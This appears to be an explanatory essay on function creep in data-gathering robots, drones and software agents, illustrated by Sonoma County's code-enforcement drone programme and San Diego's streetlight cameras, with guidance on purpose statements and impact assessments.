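# Function creep in data-gathering robots and software agents

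## What function creep means and which machines it concerns

Function creep is the gradual, contestable expansion of a data-gathering system's use beyond the purpose that justified it. Writers first applied the idea to databases, cameras and identity numbers. It now also concerns machines that travel through streets, workplaces and homes. A city or company approves one of these machines for a narrow task, such as carrying parcels or checking roofs. The machine has to record its surroundings to do that task, and people appear in the recordings. Police forces, employers and AI developers may later want those recordings for their own purposes.

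The machines fall into two broad groups. A data-gathering robot drives, flies or otherwise moves around and records its surroundings to do a task, with or without a remote operator. A software agent is an AI program that uses tools, accounts and data to carry out a task on someone's behalf.

### A definition, part by part

Writers used the term "function creep" for some thirty years before anyone examined it closely. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year use the term to criticise some technology, but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defined function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". An invented case helps explain this definition. A town hires small wheeled robots to deliver library books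 to people who cannot leave home. The robots film the pavement to steer, and the town keeps the video.

The data-processing system here consists of the robots, the stored video and the staff who handle it. Its proper activity is delivering books, because the town gave that reason when it asked residents to accept the robots. The cameras could film doorways from the first day, but that did not make filming them part of the system's proper activity. Change begins when staff use the video for other purposes. In the first month, engineers replay it to find out why a robot got stuck on a kerb. Later, the roads department checks it for cracked paving, and then parking officers look for cars that block the way. In the second year, the town uses it to list the people who sleep in doorways.

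Listing rough sleepers is the transformative use, because it turns a library service into a means of watching poor people. Engineers who study a stuck robot are still, more or less, helping to deliver books. The change happened "imperceptibly" because each use resembled the one before, so no step looked large enough to need a fresh decision. It is "therewith contestable" because the system's character changed before anyone had debated whether it should, which gives residents grounds to dispute the result. Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation by the concern caused both by the change itself and by the failure to acknowledge that it was a change of kind.

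A new use can be contestable without being wrong. The town might well win an argument about cracked paving, since wheelchair users would benefit and nobody needs to identify a passer-by. But the word "creep" already implies disapproval because, as Koops observes, it suggests stealth and uncanniness as well as slowness. A resident who uses it is making an accusation, and still has to explain what changed and why that matters.

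### From surveillance creep to function creep

The American sociologist Gary T. Marx (1989), in *Now the Techno-Snoopers Want to Get Into Our Genes*, wrote about "surveillance creep" when police forces were starting to build DNA databases. He meant the silent spread of an invasive technology beyond the limited purposes for which it was introduced. Congress, he wrote, had intended the Social Security number only for tax, but it had in effect become a national identity number. Drug testing had spread from nuclear plants to bank tellers. Marx argued that surveillance spreads because, once a system exists, each extension costs less per use, precedent makes the next intrusion look ordinary, and interest groups lobby for more. He regarded reversals as exceptions, such as the fall in domestic national-security investigations from thousands to fewer than 50 a year after the Watergate scandal and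 revelations about FBI spying on domestic groups.

Two years later, the Australian consultant Roger Clarke (1991) applied the already popular phrase "function creep" to his country's tax number in *The Tax File Number Scheme*. In 1987 the Australian government had withdrawn a plan for a national identity card after a public outcry. In 1988 it promised that only the Tax Office would use an enhanced tax number to identify people. By 1991 it had extended the number to virtually every federal benefit and pension, and the Tax Office and three other departments were to send their clients' details to the social security department for matching.

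Ministers announced most of the later extensions openly, in economic statements and budget papers, which limits what "imperceptibly" can mean. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes function creep as expansion without an explicit decision. The Australian history fits this description badly, because the government made several explicit decisions, though none was a decision to build the general identity number that the public had just rejected. A public record of each step therefore does not rule out function creep.

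The older term, "surveillance creep", remained in use alongside "function creep". Nelkin and Andrews (1999) applied it to genetic testing in *DNA identification and surveillance creep*. Writers seldom distinguish the two terms, but function creep is broader because a data system can acquire a new function that involves no surveillance.

Some related changes do not count as function creep. The study of American welfare offices uses "drift" for a system that keeps its official role but gradually performs it in a one-sided way, as when a care service comes to spend more effort on checking its clients than on helping them. Markus Naarttijärvi, writing on Swedish surveillance law in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), adds two more. In a safeguard rollback, the purpose stays the same but the protections around it weaken. An altered affordance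 is a change in technology that widens what an old rule permits. For decades, Swedish legislators reused nearly the same privacy analysis of telephone records, although records that once listed the numbers a landline had called now showed a person's movements minute by minute.

Both can happen to the library robots. If the town stores the video for a year instead of three days, it rolls back a safeguard. If it adds software that searches the video by face, the old permission to "review footage" covers something new. The stated purpose stays the same in both cases, so an inspector who compares only the stated purpose with the actual one will miss these changes.

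### Exception, rule or benefit

Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects to the idea that function creep is a departure from the norm. He argues that designers build algorithmic systems to be adaptable, so changing function is the systems' "modus operandi". For example, a model that finds tents in satellite images can be used to estimate the population of a refugee camp, and an army could use the same output. On what he calls the standard view, designers control what a system does and unwanted uses are accidents. Kornweitz thinks this belief does harm because it lets people treat routine events as anomalies and leaves open who decided the proper purpose.

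In Kornweitz's main example, the possibility of a new use was enough to put people at risk, though the function did not change. The United Nations World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to intelligence agencies. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the Americans and retaliate. The food programme stated that Palantir had no access to personal data. Kornweitz also describes a beneficial repurposing, in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used a hospital risk-scoring system's own data to show that it underrated the needs of Black patients.

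The objection is persuasive about how often function creep happens, and anyone who deploys a recording machine should expect proposals for new uses from the start. It is less helpful as a replacement for Koops's definition, which does not depend on function creep being rare. If every change counts as creep, a regulator can no longer distinguish the repair of a stuck robot from the list of rough sleepers. Kornweitz's question about who sets the baseline still matters in practice. In the library case, the town alone wrote the purpose, with no input from the people in the doorways.

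Function creep can also be frequent without being inevitable. The media scholar Mark Andrejevic, quoted in Carrigan (2015), *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, calls the repurposing of stored data "all but irresistible". The history of Denmark's police DNA database gives a more mixed picture. According to Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, parliament set up the database in 2000 for serious crimes such as homicide and sexual assault, and the law did not allow police to register burglars. Police on the island of Bornholm got round this through a loophole that let them register unidentified traces from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique could extract DNA from a cigarette butt, the kind of thing burglars tended to leave behind. One early match led to 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and in 2005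 parliament extended the database to cover most crimes that carry a prison sentence.

The same database joined a planned European network much more slowly. Governments had agreed to connect their databases by August 2011, but some countries had no database, the DNA profiles differed, and the software could not exchange data. Five years after the deadline, the network was only partly working. Bøge and Lauritsen conclude that creep happens only when people, laws and technology all allow it, and that any of them can slow it. Their evidence covers one database, but it gives some reason to think that a limit can work without blocking every route at once.

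There is also a serious case for wider use. *Understanding and Improving Data Repurposing* (Parsons, Lukyanenko and colleagues, 2025) treats the use of existing data for unforeseen tasks as an opportunity that organisations should learn to handle well. Reuse avoids waste, and *Advancing the EU Data Economy* argues that for many purposes it is more reasonable to take data that someone else has already collected. Reuse can also spare people from being recorded again. If the library robots already film the pavement, for example, the town does not need to send out a survey car.

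The OECD's *Economic and social benefits of data access and sharing* estimates the gains from sharing public-sector data at 0.1% to 1.5% of gross domestic product, rising to between 1% and 2.5% when private data is included. It cites a study by the consultancy Deloitte in which open data from London's transport authority brought benefits of up to £130 million a year. The OECD calls its figures rough. Much of the evidence comes from maps, weather, company registers and travel information, so it shows that reusing data can bring economic benefits but tells us little about reusing video of identifiable people.

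### The machines and why they record people

Data-gathering robots record people for four main reasons. A robot that moves among people must detect them to find its way and predict their movements to avoid hitting them. When it gets stuck, a remote worker needs to see through its cameras. A robot that stands alone in the street with goods inside also needs some protection against theft. The table shows how these reasons apply to each kind of robot and to software agents, which mostly have no camera but read what people write.

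| Machine | Task | Why it records people | Invented example of function creep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk delivery robot | Carries meals and parcels along pavements | To steer round pedestrians, let remote staff help, and document theft | The company sells a café chain video of the queues outside its rivals |
| Robotaxi | Drives passengers without a human driver | To avoid pedestrians and cyclists, and let staff check on passengers | An insurer buys a list of passengers who skip the seat belt |
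| Inspection or code-enforcement drone | Photographs roofs, bridges and building sites for faults or breaches of building rules | To fly safely over people; gardens also come into view beside the roof | A city looking for loose tiles counts the guests at garden parties |
| Camera car | Photographs signs, road surfaces or parked cars | To capture the street or read number plates; passers-by enter the frame | A pothole survey supplies a gym with the routes of joggers |
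| Walking inspection robot | Patrols a plant on legs, reads gauges and looks for leaks | To avoid workers on stairs and let distant staff look around | A manager uses the patrol video to time cigarette breaks |
| Home robot | Cleans, fetches things or keeps someone company | To move through rooms, follow speech and recognise the household | The supplier tells a furniture shop whose sofa is worn |
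| Software agent | Answers mail, books travel or files documents | To read messages and calendars, and keep a log that lets staff trace errors | An employer ranks staff by how quickly they answer the booking agent |

A rule against recording anyone would effectively ban most of these machines, so the limits have to govern how much they capture and what happens to the data afterwards. Home robots show why this is difficult. According to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), their audio, video and motion sensing may capture more than users mean to share, and details that seem harmless individually can together support intrusive inferences. *Beyond Tasks* (2026), a paper on robots that live with people continuously, describes how the perception that helps a robot adapt to its household also increases the amount and sensitivity of the information it holds.

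*From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) connects street cameras, which citizens have largely come to accept in exchange for security, to machines that observe routine life at home. Wisman (2013) raised a similar worry in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design* about connected household devices, which send data without anyone deciding to send it. He asked whether European policy in favour of such devices amounted to creep by design. The question also applies to robots if their makers plan from the start to collect more data than the task needs.

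### The parties and the data

Function creep can involve four parties. The operator is the organisation that deploys the machine and decides what it is for. The supplier makes or hosts the machine or its software, and often stores the recordings. The customer receives the service. A bystander is a person the machine records who is neither its operator nor its customer. With the library robots, the town is the operator, the robot company is the supplier, the reader at home is the customer, and everyone on the pavement is a bystander. For a software agent, a bystander may be a colleague whose letter is in the inbox the agent sorts. One company can be both operator and supplier, as when a robotaxi firm runs cars that it equips itself.

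Data-protection law divides responsibility differently. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, which can include a face, a voice or a number plate. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The operator is usually the controller and the supplier a processor. These roles depend on what each party does, whatever the contract calls them, so a supplier that takes recordings to improve its own product becomes a controller for that use. The regulation does not apply to a family that uses a home robot for purely domestic purposes, but it does apply to the supplier that receives the family's data.

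The EU is negotiating its definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding three sentences to it, partly to clarify when data with the names replaced by codes still counts as personal, according to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. In February 2026 the country chairing the Council, where member states negotiate, circulated a draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), that dropped the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The result matters most to suppliers that receive coded recordings and cannot identify the people in them on their own.

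Raw data is the recording as the machine made it. Derived data is what people or programs compute from it, such as a number plate, a face template (a numerical description that software can match), a map or a trained model. Tempini, a researcher at the University of Exeter, argues that data that has been transformed and recombined enough is best seen as a new object, distinct from its source. An operator can therefore delete all its video and still hold the plates and maps.

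Derived data may also fall under stricter rules than the recording. *Position* (2026), a paper on software that estimates age from faces, bases its argument on a passage of the GDPR under which a photograph becomes biometric data only after technical processing that allows unique identification. A video frame of a recognisable woman crossing the road is thus personal data, and a face template that software computes from it to identify her is also biometric data. The paper considers the objection that somebody could retrain an age-estimation model to extract identities. It answers that the law handles such misuse through security requirements and purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one.

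## How to tell that a deployment has widened

Outsiders seldom see an organisation decide to put a machine to a new use, and sometimes nobody inside makes a clear decision. But outsiders can ask for documents such as trip logs, lists of user accounts, software release notes and successive versions of a policy. The right document depends on how the deployment has widened.

### Four routes and the sign of each

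A deployment widens most simply when the same operator uses it to answer a new question. In the library case, this happens when the town sends its robots past the shops to look for broken paving. An inspector can look for this in the reasons staff record for each trip. Counting the log entries for each reason by year shows whether the mix has changed. This only works if staff always record a reason more specific than "official business".

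A deployment also widens when a new party gets access. San Diego's police, for example, began to use video from streetlights that the city had bought to save energy and study traffic. An inspector should check the list of user accounts for when each account was opened and whether its holder works outside the department that runs the machine. The list shows only who had access, so the inspector should also sample the access log to see who used it. Even the log can miss a police officer who asks a friend in that department to run a search.

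A software update can widen a deployment without any decision by the operator, as when the library robots' supplier adds a tool that searches the stored video for people. The change appears in the release notes, the supplier's list of what changed in each version, but suppliers write these for technicians and may describe a search for people as better object recognition. A safer check is to ask a user what the system can do now that it could not do when it was approved.

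The last route, the reuse of stored recordings, is the hardest to spot because it involves no new trips and so doesn't change the trip log. The usual sign is a policy change, such as a longer retention period or a new clause on sharing. Exports of files many months old are also worth asking about.

Policy changes can signal any of the four routes, and they may come before the new use. Some are easy to find. In October 2026, San Francisco's police commission voted 5 to 1 to advance a new drone policy, which still needed approval from the city's elected supervisors (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*). According to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026), fights over police drones have turned routine local hearings across California into high-stakes contests. Residents are much less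 likely to notice when an agency rewrites its rules internally, which is part of what happened in Sonoma County.

### Sonoma County's drones

Code-enforcement inspectors in Sonoma County, California, deal with breaches of building, zoning and health rules. In January 2017, after the state's voters had eased the cannabis laws, the inspectors also took over from the sheriff the job of finding people who grew cannabis without a permit. In May 2019 a county commission approved a grant for drones, for "convenient identification of non-permitted cannabis cultivation sites". The inspectors had written in their application that they would concentrate on remote sites. Flights began that September.

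In June 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, and the law firm O'Melveny & Myers sued the county on behalf of three residents. Most of what the public knows about the programme comes from their court filing, ACLU of Northern California's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2025). The county denied every allegation, and the two sides settled before the court ruled. The figures in the complaint are still somewhat credible because the ACLU took them from the county's own flight log, which it combined with records of fines and property data, though it tabulated them as the county's opponent. The claims about what inspectors intended, or how much harm they did, remain allegations.

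The ACLU counted more than 700 flights and at least 5,600 photographs by the time it sued. It sorted the flights by the reason in the log:

| Year | Cannabis flights | Other flights | Other flights as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (from September) | 19 | 4 | 17.4% |
| 2020 | 138 | 20 | 12.7% |
| 2021 | 153 | 17 | 10.0% |
| 2022 | 95 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 94 | 39 | 29.3% |
| 2024 (to early autumn) | 62 | 53 | 46.1% |

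The ACLU's own table shows that cannabis flights rose until 2021 and that the share of other flights fell for three years in a row. Yet the ACLU described a steady trend since 2019, with cannabis flights falling and other flights rising each year. An inspector who checked the log at the end of 2022 would have concluded that the programme was settling into its stated purpose.

The change came in 2023, when other flights rose from 4 to 39 while cannabis flights hardly changed. Zoning and unpermitted construction accounted for 33 of the 39. In 2024, zoning and building matters accounted for 41 of the 53 other flights. Other flights made up 46% of the total that year, but this share exaggerates the increase because cannabis flights fell. If cannabis flights had stayed at 94, the share would have been about 36%. Tabulations like this should therefore report counts as well as percentages.

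In Reason's *California county used drones to spy on homes* (2026), ACLU lawyer Nick Hidalgo said that enforcement had driven out most growers, so the inspectors, who had no other reason to fly, found new ones. The log only partly supports this. Cannabis flights fell by more than a third in 2022, but other flights fell too, and they jumped only a year later, after the county had rewritten its drone policy.

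### What the policy change showed

According to the complaint, the 2019 policy let inspectors launch a drone only after a complaint about a particular property, and only when other methods were unavailable or less effective. It also told them to focus on open land. The version the agency's director approved on 18 November 2022 dropped all three limits and allowed "discretionary proactive investigations".

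During the revision, staff considered a rule against deliberately recording homes and yards without a warrant. The sheriff's office already had a policy restricting such surveillance. Jesse Cablk, the supervisor who had flown the most missions, objected in an email that inspectors "do look at residences, yards, enclosures, sheds, greenhouses". The agency left the rule out. Anyone who had compared the two versions of the policy in December 2022 would have had a warning before the new flights appeared in the log, though this sequence does not prove that the new policy caused them. Residents had little chance to compare the versions because the agency did not post the policy on its website. When a newspaper asked in November 2022 whether inspectors used drones to look for code violations, a manager had the press office reply that they used "all tools legally available to them".

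The 2019 policy also complicates the claim that the programme started with cannabis alone, because it already covered junkyards, unpermitted construction, grading and drainage. Ronald Cupp, a resident who brought a separate federal case, quoted that passage in his complaint, and the judge repeated it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. A zoning flight in 2023 therefore departed from the purpose in the grant application but not from the subjects in the policy. The clearer change was in what could trigger a flight, since the first policy required a complaint.

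If the ACLU reads the older policy correctly, inspectors seem to have been doing some of what the revised policy allows before it took effect. The ACLU found that, of 238 flights between 2021 and 2023 that led to alleged cannabis violations, staff had started 84.9% on their own initiative. One inspector wrote that he had "self-initiated 54 out of 100 cases" in 2022, when the older policy was in force for most of the year.

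Sorting the same flights by place gives a different result from sorting them by purpose. The programme was described in the grant application as covering remote sites, but 59.1% of flights went to properties within a mile of a city, and 74.7% to land zoned for homes. Most of these flights were for cannabis, so they appear to be within the programme's scope when sorted by purpose. It also helps to check outcomes, because a flight made to look for cannabis would still count as a cannabis flight if it led to a fine for a shed. More than 70% of the cannabis flights in 2023 turned up no alleged violation.

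The photographs were another source of evidence. The 2022 policy told staff not to keep data on identifiable people, yet the county's files included a picture of a man gardening. One photograph aimed at a single suspected property also showed at least six homes and their back gardens. The plaintiff Suzanne Brock, who owns a stable, found that a drone had zoomed in on the outdoor bathtub that she and her daughter used. She had asked for her file in February 2025, and the county sent the pictures the next day. A request like hers is easy to make, but nobody had told her about the flight, and she asked only after an official had shown her some of the images.

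### The county's defence

In its *Answer to Complaint* (2025), the County of Sonoma denied that the residents had a valid claim or had suffered any injury. It argued that the flights were a proper exercise of its legal authority, served a compelling public interest and followed earlier court decisions. It added that its staff had believed in good faith that the flights were constitutional, and that the residents had weakened their own case by breaking the code.

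In Reason's *They Thought Legal Weed Meant Freedom. Then the Drones Came* (2025), a spokesperson argued that owners had received due process and that the county had repeatedly won rulings ordering them to clean up their land. Rebecca Hermosillo, who chairs the county's board of supervisors, said she understood why inspectors had turned to drones in such a rural area, but wanted clearer limits.

This argument has some merit. Inspectors dealt with septic tanks, landslips and unsafe wiring long before they owned a drone, and a neighbour downhill from a bad septic system may be glad that someone looked. On this view, the drone was simply a better tool for their ordinary work. But the argument is stronger for flights that follow a complaint or other evidence of a hazard than for flights prompted by an inspector's hunch, which the 2022 policy allowed.

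The claim that courts had approved the flights is weaker than it sounds, at least for the federal case. The judge dismissed Cupp's constitutional claims against two inspectors because Cupp had not shown that the flight breached a clearly established right. This rule, called qualified immunity, protects officials where the law is unsettled, and a dismissal on that ground does not mean that the flight was lawful. The judge had at first let Cupp's claim against the county over its policy go forward. The three residents relied on a 1985 California Supreme Court decision against warrantless aerial surveillance of a home and its surroundings. That case concerned a plane at 1,600 feet, and the settlement came before the court could decide how the decision applied to drones that often flew below 100 feet.

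### The 2026 settlement, term by term

The county had paused the programme by August 2026 while it negotiated, according to High Times' *Sonoma County Drone Surveillance* (2026). The ACLU announced the settlement on 2 September. The terms below come from SecurityInfoWatch's *ACLU Settlement Curbs Code Enforcement Drone Surveillance in California* and ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Settles Lawsuit with Sonoma County, Curbing Invasive Runaway Drone Surveillance Program* (2026).

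| Subject | What the county agreed to | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Homes and the land immediately around them | Get an inspection warrant, or consent from an owner, tenant or resident, before a drone flies over, monitors or records them | Fly without either in an emergency |
| Open fields | Blur any home that a drone records by chance before releasing the images to the public | Fly over fields without a warrant or consent |
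| Criminal cases | Seek a warrant based on probable cause if drone evidence could support a criminal case, and not refer minor offences to prosecutors on drone evidence alone without one | Refer cases without that warrant where a legal exception applies |
| Storage | Delete images after 30 days, or 30 days after an investigation closes | Keep them longer where the law requires it |
| Sharing | Not give images of homes to third parties | Share them where the law requires it |
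| Notice | Tell owners or residents when a drone has, or may have, recorded their property | Use drones without telling the wider public about each flight |
| Oversight | Send flight logs to the ACLU every six months for two years, and write a new policy through a public process | Stop sending the logs after two years |
| Money and liability | Pay each of the three plaintiffs $50,000 | Continue its code cases against them, having admitted no liability |

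The settlement still lets county inspectors use drones to look for more than cannabis, including junkyards and unpermitted decks. But a flight over somebody's home now generally needs a warrant or a resident's consent, and each warrant application creates a record outside the inspectors' office.

The terms also limit sharing and criminal referrals, which keeps new parties away from the images, and require deletion, which leaves fewer old pictures to reuse. Neither account mentions any limit on new analysis software. Such a limit would matter most over open fields, where inspectors can still fly freely. The agreement is three months old, so it is too early to know whether inspectors will keep to it. The department's director expects to bring the new policy to the board in 2027.

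### Logs, lawsuits and interviews

A flight log contains what the pilot chose to write, and it can contradict other papers from the same office. In February 2020 an inspector applied for a warrant and said that a colleague had walked past the property and smelled cannabis. According to the complaint, the log shows that the two men flew a drone over the property the same day, which the application did not mention. In another case the county told a court that it had made a "right-of-way inspection" of land behind a high fence, on a day when a drone took 20 photographs there. In both cases, comparing the log with the court papers showed that the papers had left out a drone flight.

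Comparing each police drone flight with the emergency call that supposedly prompted it can help show whether drone use has widened. In 2024, WIRED magazine made this comparison for Chula Vista, a Californian city whose police publish records of their drone flights and say that they send drones out in response to calls. About one flight in ten had no stated purpose and matched no call. Such gaps may come from poor record-keeping rather than wider use, and outsiders cannot tell which without the video and the dispatch records. An official auditor with access to both could settle the question for a sample of flights. The ACLU alleged that Sonoma's inspectors did not regularly audit compliance with their own policy.

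Lawsuits bring internal emails and policy drafts into public view, but lawyers select the evidence and frame it around a legal question. The Sonoma case was about whether the county needed a warrant, so we learn more from it about homes and yards than about whether zoning flights did any good. Settlements usually end cases before a judge has tested the facts.

Interviews can reveal uses that no log would record. Trishant Simlai and Chris Sandbrook's *The gendered forest* (2024) describes such uses around the Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India, where forest staff use drones and camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras meant for wildlife. Simlai spent 14 months in the area and interviewed about 270 people, including many women who gathered firewood and grass in the forest. They told him that rangers flew drones over them to frighten them away, although they had a legal right to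 be there. A camera trap had photographed a woman relieving herself, and the picture spread on local Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Some women had begun to talk and sing more quietly because of the cameras, which made them more likely to surprise a tiger or an elephant.

A count of flights by purpose might have shown nothing unusual at Corbett, because a flight used to chase women out of a forest can be logged as an ordinary patrol. A flight log would not have included the photograph. However, this kind of fieldwork cannot show how often such things happened, and it covers only one reserve.

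People also misremember, or cannot know whose machine they saw. Reason reported that a retired firefighter in Sonoma received his first citation in September 2017, after a drone spotted his greenhouse. The county's log begins two years after that citation. Either he was wrong about how inspectors found the greenhouse, another agency flew the drone, or the county was flying drones before it kept a log. The next step would be to request purchase records and the sheriff's flight records.

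## Stating the purpose before launch and deciding who may change it

In Sonoma County, the grant application and the drone policy described different tasks, so each side could cite a document that supported it. An operator can avoid much of that argument by writing one purpose statement before the machine is first used, setting out what it is for, what it must not do and who may change either. The statement is useful only if an outsider could tell when the operator breaks it.

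### A statement that somebody can break

Suppose a city wants a small wheeled robot to survey its pavements. A vague purpose statement might read, "The robot will gather street data to improve safety, accessibility and quality of life, and for related municipal purposes." Almost nothing the city did with the video would breach this. Staff could use it to list people sleeping in doorways and defend the list as a safety measure. A testable statement answers six questions.

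| Question | Testable statement | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| What does the robot look for? | Cracks wider than 2 cm, missing kerb ramps, and obstacles that leave less than 1.2 m to pass, on the streets in the attached list | A report on anything else, or a trip down an unlisted street |
| Who must it not observe? | It does not identify, count or follow people. It reports an obstacle by position and remaining width, never as a tent or a home | A people-search tool in the software, or the word "tent" in a report |
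| Who may see the data? | Two named posts in the roads department, and the supplier's remote driver while the robot is stuck | An account in anyone else's name |
| What counts as a change? | A new target, street, sensor, software function or recipient, or a longer retention period | Any of these without a recorded approval |
| Who approves a change? | The city council, by public vote. The roads director may add streets and faults in the city's own property, and publishes each addition | A change with no vote and no notice |
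| When does permission end? | After 24 months, unless the council votes to renew it | A trip after that date |

The exclusions need the most care, because a robot looking for something permitted can also detect something forbidden. A tent that blocks the pavement is an obstacle, so the robot would find it while doing what the city approved. If the robot reports only the obstacle's position and width, the city's files won't contain a list of tents, but the crew sent to clear the obstacle will still discover that someone lives there.

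A strict statement can also delay useful changes. The robot will pass broken street lamps, and residents would reasonably wonder why the city needed a council vote before the robot could report one. The director may therefore approve small additions. These can add up, so at renewal the council should see the whole list and compare the robot's present work with the first version of the statement.

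Vague entries in the access log can undermine a stated purpose. Until October 2026, San Diego police officers could choose "other" as their reason for searching the city's number-plate records, according to *San Diego police will no longer use "other" as reason for searching* (Hargrove and Balc, 2026). The department said it would remove the option.

### An impact assessment, step by step

An impact assessment is a written study, made before launch, of the harm a system could do and how the operator will prevent it. The GDPR requires one when data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, as with large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place. San Diego has its own version under a 2022 city law, the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance. According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance*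 (2026), a department writes an impact report, which examines the technology, and a use policy, which sets the rules. The board advises writing them together because a risk found in the report often requires a new rule in the policy.

For the pavement robot, the San Diego procedure would run as follows:

1. The roads department collects the facts: how the robot works, where it will go, what it costs and whether the supplier will store the video. It lists what the robot will record by accident and anything that software will compute from the recordings.
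2. It compares alternatives, including some that involve no surveillance, such as inspectors on foot. It must explain why each is worse, and report what happened in other places that bought similar robots.
3. It asks who could suffer. People who live on the street would appear in the video far more often than people who drive.
4. It gives each risk a control, and each control a test. In one of the board's examples, the risk is unauthorised use and the control is a system that demands a valid incident number. The auditor then checks that the program will not run without one.
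5. It holds an advertised public meeting in every council district where the robot will work, and sends both documents to the privacy board.
6. The board supports the plan, asks for changes, objects or makes no recommendation. If it does nothing for 90 days, the department may go to the council anyway.
7. The council may approve the robot only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the policy protects civil rights, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. It can rewrite the policy to meet this standard.
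8. By 1 February each year, the department reports on uses, sharing, complaints, policy violations and costs, and the council decides whether the robot may continue.

The yearly report must also list software updates that expanded what the technology can do, including updates the supplier made on its own. The board tells departments that leaving such changes to the supplier without monitoring them is "no longer acceptable practice".

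Departments also need the council's approval before using a technology for a purpose or in a place that the approved policy does not describe. Emergencies that involve danger of death, serious injury or significant property damage are exempt. A privacy board cannot block a department by failing to act, but if the council does not approve an existing technology within four meetings of first considering it, staff must stop using it.

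The department that wants a machine also writes the assessment, and it has an obvious reason to play down the risks. The board and the public meetings are meant to correct this, but they depend on what the department tells them.

### San Diego's streetlights, 2016 to 2020

San Diego adopted these rules because of a streetlight project. In 2016 the council agreed to a $30 million partnership with General Electric to fit thousands of streetlights with energy-saving lamps and sensors that would supply public data on weather, traffic and parking. The city expected the energy savings to cover the cost, according to journalist Jesse Marx in *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"*.

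Police took well over a year to realise that the sensors on some 3,000 streetlights included cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras. In 2018 officers began using the video to solve crimes. Most residents learned only in 2019, from news reports, that the streetlights were filming them.

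The early police cases are a serious argument for wider use. Detectives used the video to investigate a deadly shooting at a fast-food restaurant. Other footage showed a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away, and later helped convict the deputy. A strict ban on police use would have kept both recordings out of court.

But the city had promoted the project for its benefits and had no ordinance governing who could use the video. It promised that police would use the cameras only for serious offences. In 2020 officers used them to investigate people at Black Lives Matter protests. The project also largely failed at its original purpose. Jesse Marx reports that the city never produced the promised public data and that maintenance cost far more than it saved on energy.

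That summer the council blocked further funding and Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered staff to shut the network down, but they could not. General Electric had sold the technology to Ubicquia, a Florida company. Ubicquia's chief executive said the devices had not been designed with a software switch and his staff would have to write one. He had earlier offered to keep giving police access for free after the devices stopped collecting traffic and environmental data. The mayor accepted, then changed his mind after more protest. If that arrangement had lasted, police would have kept using the devices after every purpose the council had approved had ended.

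The city eventually cut the internet connection, but the cameras had power and kept recording. Police with a warrant could download footage by hand within five days, before the devices erased it. The cameras later broke down for lack of maintenance. An expiry date is of little use if nobody has checked that the operator can switch the machine off, so the first step of the assessment should include this check.

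### The ordinance in practice

The council passed the TRUST Ordinance in August 2022 and gave departments a year to put the surveillance technologies they already had through the new procedure. StateScoop's *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego* reported that by July 2023 departments had identified about 300 technologies and fully reviewed none. An adviser to Mayor Todd Gloria told the council that covering 300 technologies in nine council districts would take about 2,700 public meetings. She assumed a separate meeting for each technology in every district, although a department could presumably cover several at once. The meetings were still a burden, and some drew almost nobody. One resident said that five people and two police officers had come to a session on body-worn cameras.

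Gloria first wanted to abolish the deadline, according to the local public broadcaster KPBS (2023). After TRUST SD, a coalition of privacy and civil-rights groups, sent a critical letter, he adopted its proposal for a three-year extension. The council unanimously agreed to move the deadline to September 2026, which meant reviewing seven or eight technologies a month.

At the same meeting it exempted databases and software for internal administration. Government Technology's examples are programs that track job applicants and programs that manage messages between elected officials and residents. The exemption saves the city a lot of pointless paperwork, but it could also cover a software agent that sorts residents' letters, depending on how the city classifies the agent.

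The council cut the ordinance further in 2024. Gloria argued that it was too broad and hampered the city's work (KPBS, 2024). The digital-rights group EFF objected that the council had removed many of the provisions meant to make police surveillance transparent.

The extra three years did not clear the backlog. In July 2026, according to minutes of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026), a city official handed out a list of technologies that the board had not yet seen. Departments were still preparing the documents and expected reviews to start by September, the month the extension ended. A deadline for 300 reviews should come with a schedule that puts the riskiest technologies first, and the board's guide calls for such a ranking.

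The police streetlight proposal moved much faster. In 2023 the department proposed 500 new cameras combined with automated number-plate readers, which record every passing car. The privacy board objected, partly because police had told it too little about the suppliers, the AI features, security and possible alternatives, but the council approved the system in August. According to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*, the majority argued that the city had followed its ordinance and that the policy was working as intended. A police union leader called the approval "a vote for public safety". In November the council approved a five-year agreement with Ubicquia and the plate-reader company Flock Safety, at about $2 million a year after installation, according to Wray (2023), *Three years after deactivation, smart streetlights are back in San Diego*.

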